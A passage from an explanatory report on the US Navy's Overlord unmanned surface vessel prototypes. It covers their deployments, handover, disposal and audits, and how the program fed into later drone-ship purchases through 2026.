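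The 109 interventions that Searles set aside deserve more attention. Some were for convenience, as when an operator wanted to go faster or slower than the software did. Others were responses to faults in government communications equipment, such as encryption that lost synchronization or needed its keys reloaded, and some of these faults required a person on board to fix them. Searles was right that they aren't evidence about the steering software. But on an empty ship they could be worse than a clumsy turn, because a ship that can't decrypt its orders can't take part in a battle or fire a missile. The Navy didn't publish how many of the 109 interventions involved communications faults.

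Daley was more positive about communications, telling reporters that command and control had become one of the most mature parts of the concept, according to Navy Times' *US Navy's four unmanned ships return from Pacific deployment* (2024). He may have meant the procedures, which his staff had rehearsed in many combinations, rather than the equipment. But he said that connecting the ships and their payloads to the wider network of sensors and weapons needed more work. Mariner ran a version of the Aegis combat system, the software that destroyers use to manage their sensors and weapons, but the division wanted closer integration.

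### Far from port

Daley said the deployment had taught his division what it would need to maintain the ships overseas, and that plans for operating and sustaining them were nearly ready. Valenti reported one intervention for machinery or electrical systems every 17 days, so a ship on a 50-day passage would need about three. Ranger and Mariner had people aboard to deal with faults, but even a minor fault on an empty ship could mean sending out a repair team or a tow.

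The Navy also relied heavily on a contractor. In August 2023, Leidos (2023) announced a task order worth up to about $95 million over three years to manage, operate and maintain the Overlord and medium vessels. In land-based testing, a diesel generator ran for 720 hours, or 30 days, with no maintenance or human intervention, a milestone Congress had set before the LUSV could enter formal development, according to NAVSEA. That was better than anything the ships had shown at sea, but a generator on land doesn't face waves, salt and a changing load from the rest of a ship.

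Nobody attacked the ships, jammed them in any test the Navy described, or tried to board them. Daley spoke of long transits in "benign waters or uncontested waters". Boarding is a particular worry because an uncrewed vessel has no one aboard to resist. The U.S. Naval Institute published an article arguing that remotely piloted vessels don't meet the collision regulations as written, and that foreign adversaries exploit this weakness to seize American ones. The Congressional Research Service lists miscalculation and escalation at sea among the issues that large unmanned vessels raise for Congress. A rival might be more willing to seize an empty ship than a crewed one, and American commanders would then have to decide how much force was justified over a ship with no sailors aboard.

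## The handover to the Navy and what became of the ships

SCO ended its part of the program in December 2021 with a final demonstration that tested the ships' autonomy and reliability and included a fleet exercise. At a Surface Navy Association symposium the next month, Captain Small, the Navy's program manager, said of the demonstration that "we found some shortcomings in those areas of reliability and operability", according to TWZ's *Pentagon’s Ghost Fleet Program Ends*.

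In his published remarks, Small didn't say what had gone wrong or how often. He presumably used "reliability" to mean whether the machinery and software kept working, and "operability" to mean how well people could run the ships. Both matter more when nobody is aboard to work around a fault. The problems continued after the program ended, since the ships still needed an intervention "of concern" every two to four days during the 2023 Pacific deployment.

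NAVSEA was more positive, announcing that the program had met its objective and that the fleet exercises had shown that unmanned surface vessels were feasible. The two statements are compatible because feasibility is a modest claim.

Small expected the Navy's experimental squadron to receive the ships in January 2022. SCO formally transferred the program to PEO USC, the Navy's buying office for unmanned ships, at a ceremony at Naval Base San Diego on March 3. By then Nomad and Ranger had traveled 28,982 nautical miles in autonomous mode, according to NAVSEA. The two voyages to California and the Dawn Blitz exercise account for about 9,800 of those miles, or a third. The other 19,000 or so came from tests that the Pentagon described only briefly or not at all. NAVSEA didn't publish the total distance the ships sailed, so people outside the program can't calculate what share was autonomous.

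SCO spent about $370 million on the effort over three years. Small told the symposium that the Navy was getting the ships "free of charge", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The Defense Department had paid for them, though not from the Navy's budget. The money also paid for control software and other technology that the Navy could reuse, so dividing the total by two, which gives $185 million per ship, overstates the price of each ship. The value of the handover to the Navy depends on how much of that technology it reused.

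### Two ships from SCO and two from the Navy

SCO produced only two of the four Overlord ships, Nomad and Ranger. GAO reported in April 2022 that the Navy had received two prototypes from SCO and ordered two more, and NAVSEA's announcement of the transfer makes the same distinction. Some accounts credit SCO with all four. Breaking Defense's *SCO ends Project Overlord, shifts unmanned vessels to Navy* (2022) reported that the program had produced four vessels, and TWZ wrote that SCO had developed them.

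The Navy's two ships, Mariner and Vanguard, were still under construction on the Gulf Coast in 2021, according to Defense Daily's *Two More Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels To Sail Next Year*. They share the Overlord name with the program's other two ships, and the Navy planned to operate all four together.

Nomad left the fleet first. It sailed in RIMPAC 2022 but not in the 2023 Pacific deployment. On December 29, 2023, the General Services Administration (GSA), which sells surplus federal property, listed it for auction. The Navy doesn't appear to have announced the disposal beforehand, according to The War Zone. Bidding started at $50,000, and GSA described Nomad as operational but in need of maintenance.

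Nomad sold in 2024 for $2.11 million. Its buyer, Curtin Maritime, renamed it Blair C and uses it as a crew boat, according to NavSource's *Nomad (OUSV-1)*. The price is a poor measure of the program's worth, since the buyer was paying for a ten-year-old supply vessel and the Navy could keep what it had learned from the software. Still, the Navy had kept the ship, which it got for free, for less than two years. It may have seen little reason to pay for Nomad's repairs once it had Mariner, which was newer and larger.

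Ranger and Mariner stayed in Navy service as test ships. In August 2025, more than three years after the transfer, the Navy listed both at Port Hueneme, still owned by the acquisition office. Navy contractors still operated them, together with two units, Surface Development Group One and Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One.

In 2021 defense officials expected both new ships to join the Navy by the end of fiscal year 2022, but Vanguard's builder, Austal USA, did not launch it in Mobile until December 13, 2023. That date comes from a NAVSEA photo caption, and many accounts instead give January 2024, when the launch was reported. The Navy still listed the ship as under construction in August 2025, almost three years after the original target.

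A design change may explain part of the delay. Rear Admiral Moton told Defense Daily in 2022 that the Navy had lengthened Vanguard from 194 to 205 feet so it could carry heavier payloads and more fuel. Range and payload were central to SCO's 2017 request, and the Navy evidently wanted more of both than the earlier hulls offered.

Vanguard is the first Overlord ship designed for autonomy from the start. MarineLink's *Austal USA Launches Large USV Vanguard for US Navy* describes it as the Navy's first unmanned surface vessel "purpose-built for autonomous operations from the keel-up", but Sea Hunter and Seahawk, also designed to sail without crews, came earlier. Vanguard could show whether designing for autonomy produces a more reliable ship than converting a supply boat does, but only after it has spent some time at sea.

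After outfitting and tests, Vanguard was to sail to San Diego and join Ranger and Mariner, according to NAVSEA's *US Navy Christens Newest Unmanned Surface Vessel Vanguard*. The August 2025 list appears to give the latest official status of all four ships. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Vanguard has made that voyage or the Navy has accepted the ship.

### Objections from Congress

Congress questioned whether the machinery was reliable and whether the autonomy software was mature enough, according to the Congressional Research Service. TWZ reported that some lawmakers also doubted that the ships would fit into naval operations or deter adversaries.

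Because of these doubts, Congress required the machinery tests on land and, in its defense policy law for fiscal year 2021, ordered the Navy to compare the LUSV with other ways of launching missiles from the surface fleet, according to GAO. By then the Navy planned to use the vessel mainly to add missiles for attacking enemy ships, so the comparison examined the main reason for building it. The Navy also delayed the LUSV by five years.

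The Navy answered the objection about machinery by running its generator for the required 720 hours without maintenance. In December 2024, NAVSEA announced that the Navy had completed the final testing milestone for its unmanned surface vessel program. But the Navy abandoned the LUSV as a separate program within a year, so the tests never led to the ship for which Congress had demanded them.

Lawmakers may also have turned against crew-optional ships, the compromise that made the Overlord voyages possible. A December 2025 article in The War Zone, cited by the Congressional Research Service, reported that a law could bar such designs from the Navy's drone ship program. A ban would make sense for ships meant to be cheap and expendable, since bunks, toilets and a bridge add cost and take up space. But it would also leave no one aboard to intervene when a ship made a mistake, as people did on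 the prototypes.

### What the auditors found

GAO published its review of the Navy's unmanned vessels a month after the transfer. It found that the Navy had no criteria for judging when a prototype was ready for the next phase. The finding applied to Overlord, because the Navy had accepted two ships and ordered two more without deciding what they had to achieve.

GAO also asked for a schedule showing how the prototypes fitted together. The most detailed answer it received was one briefing slide per prototype. It couldn't tell from the slides when the Navy expected to learn from Overlord, or whether the lessons would arrive in time to affect the LUSV's design and requirements. Navy officials replied that the work was at an early stage and that budget changes had already upset the schedule several times. Such changes would have put a detailed timetable out of date, but most of them would not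 have affected a simple list of what the Navy needed to know before each purchase.

Software was another problem. The Navy was writing common rules, called the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, so that one company's software would work with other companies' vessels and payloads. Overlord didn't conform to these rules, and neither did Sea Hunter, Seahawk or the Navy's largest undersea drone. GAO warned that this could lead to costly retrofits.

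SCO had anticipated the same problem when it asked for open interfaces in 2017. The prototypes were also under way before the Navy finished its rules, so some mismatch was unsurprising. The Navy planned to bring the Overlord ships into its new software laboratory first, in fiscal year 2022. Engineers there could build updates and test them in simulation before trying them at sea.

The mismatch partly reflected the Navy's spending choices. The Navy had spent about $1.9 billion on unmanned vessels since 2015 but had requested only $293 million, about 15 percent as much, for the software, data and simulation tools the vessels would share. Senior officials told GAO that it was easier to win support for a ship because it was tangible. They wanted to get prototypes to the fleet quickly to prove that the concept worked. Overlord served that purpose well, since a ship sailing through the Panama Canal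 is easier to show people than a data repository. Scientists at the Office of Naval Research thought the Navy should have built the shared tools first.

GAO also doubted that leaving out the crew would save money. The Navy's 2020 shipbuilding plan set aside $4.3 billion for 21 unmanned vessels over five years, but this excluded operating costs and most of the cost of the shared software. The Navy said the technology was too immature to estimate operating costs. It had relied on automation to reduce crews on its warships before, but the systems didn't work as intended. Maintenance costs rose sharply, and the Navy had to send sailors back.

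The Navy generally agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, including those on criteria and schedules. But GAO understood the Navy to mean that it would not make a full cost estimate until acquisition policy required one. GAO's criticisms show that in 2022 the Navy had no organized way of using Overlord's results to make decisions about later ships, not that the program failed at sea. This makes Overlord's influence on those ships hard to trace.

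### From LUSV to thirty medium vessels

Nomad and Ranger had their clearest influence on the other Overlord ships. NAVSEA called the advances made with them a "catalyst" for buying Mariner and Vanguard. The Navy also put competing commercial sensors on the different ships to find the best fit for the LUSV, according to Defense Daily. This was a sensible use of several similar hulls, but if the Navy chose a sensor from this comparison, it had little chance to use it on an LUSV.

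In 2025 the Navy merged the LUSV and MUSV into the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC), a family of vessels that would carry weapons or sensors in containers. On July 28 it asked companies for proposals and gave them two weeks to reply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy's budget documents described a ship that could cross oceans and combined "proven commercial vessel specifications" with existing military payloads.

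That sounds a lot like Overlord, which had already put a missile launcher in a container on the deck of a supply boat. But containers and commercial hulls are obvious ways to save money, so the resemblance doesn't prove influence. The budget passages that the Congressional Research Service quotes say that prototypes would shape MASC's requirements, but they name Sea Hunter, Seahawk and a vessel from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, not the Overlord ships. The U.S. Navy makes a looser connection in its description of Overlord, saying that MASC would continue the same kind of prototyping and testing.

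MASC lasted less than a year. In April 2026, two Navy officials told a Senate subcommittee that the Navy had canceled the competition in favor of a new purchase of medium vessels (Gassler and Trinque, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). Rebecca Gassler ran the Navy's new buying office for robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque directed surface warfare on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations. Under the new plan, companies would build vessels largely with their own money and demonstrate them at sea. Companies that succeeded could then receive production contracts without another competition.

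Their testimony is the best evidence that Overlord affected the later programs. They said the change followed "years of valuable testing with prototypes like the Overlord and Sea Hunter", and that the technology was now mature enough for the Navy to stop paying for prototypes. But they didn't cite any test results. They spent more time explaining that the fleet needed vessels quickly and that market research had found suitable commercial ones. Overlord probably made officials more confident that such ships could work, but the testimony doesn't show that the program determined what the Navy asked companies to build.

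GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a broader review published in June, found that the Navy had researched such systems for decades "with limited success transitioning these efforts into acquisition programs". GAO blamed turnover among senior leaders, changing priorities and competition for money with traditional ships. It singled out the LUSV program for fixing its requirements too early, which left less room to apply lessons from prototypes.

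The public version of that review doesn't name Overlord, and GAO finished the work behind it in March 2025, before MASC began. GAO also credited experiments with helping the Navy refine its concepts of operation and inform requirements. The review is therefore fair evidence that the path from prototype to purchase was poor during Overlord's time, but it can't show what happened in 2026.

The Navy made the purchase that September, awarding agreements to Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies for ten medium vessels each, at an average of $40 million per vessel, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). The order comes to about $1.2 billion, a little over three times what SCO spent on Overlord. The Navy expects the first vessels before the end of fiscal year 2027. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, wrote that the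 Navy had "persistently struggled" with larger unmanned fleets. This order was a step beyond buying prototypes one or two at a time.

Seven companies had begun testing their systems at sea that summer, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). The Navy judged how well the vessels could sense their surroundings, follow COLREGS and complete a long mission. SCO had wanted the same abilities from Overlord nine years earlier, but now success led directly to a production contract, which gave companies a much stronger reason to fix faults in their systems.

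Leidos, the company most closely associated with Overlord, developed Ranger and supplied its navigation software. It completed the tests but did not win any of the September production agreements. The Navy could still use lessons from Ranger in its requirements or its own control systems, but Naval Today reported the awards as a result of the 2026 tests and did not mention Overlord.

### The vessel that sailed with a carrier

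On October 14, 2026, acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced that the carrier Theodore Roosevelt's strike group had deployed with a medium-sized unmanned surface vessel. No carrier group had done so before. Cao didn't name the vessel, and Navy spokespeople wouldn't either, according to Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*.

The unmanned vessel that deployed with the carrier strike group was almost certainly Seahawk. Leidos confirmed on September 8 that Seahawk was operating with the group, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). That month the Navy also released pictures of the destroyer Chafee practicing refueling with Seahawk, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026).

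Reports differ on when the group left. Cao gave October 8, while Naval Today and Vincent reported a departure in late September. The September date is more plausible because the carrier arrived in Yokosuka, Japan, about 4,900 nautical miles from San Diego, on October 16. Leaving on October 8 would have meant averaging more than 25 knots.

Leidos built Seahawk outside the Overlord program, under a contract that the Office of Naval Research awarded in December 2017. The ship displaces 145 long tons, less than a quarter as much as an Overlord vessel. Cao invited his audience to imagine "having more guns out there", but Leidos delivered Seahawk unarmed, and the Navy hasn't disclosed what it carried on this deployment.

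Overlord may still have helped indirectly. The same Navy unit had operated both types of vessel, and its sailors had practiced with them together at RIMPAC and across the Pacific. That experience probably made it easier to send Seahawk with a carrier, although Cao didn't mention Overlord in the remarks Vincent reported.
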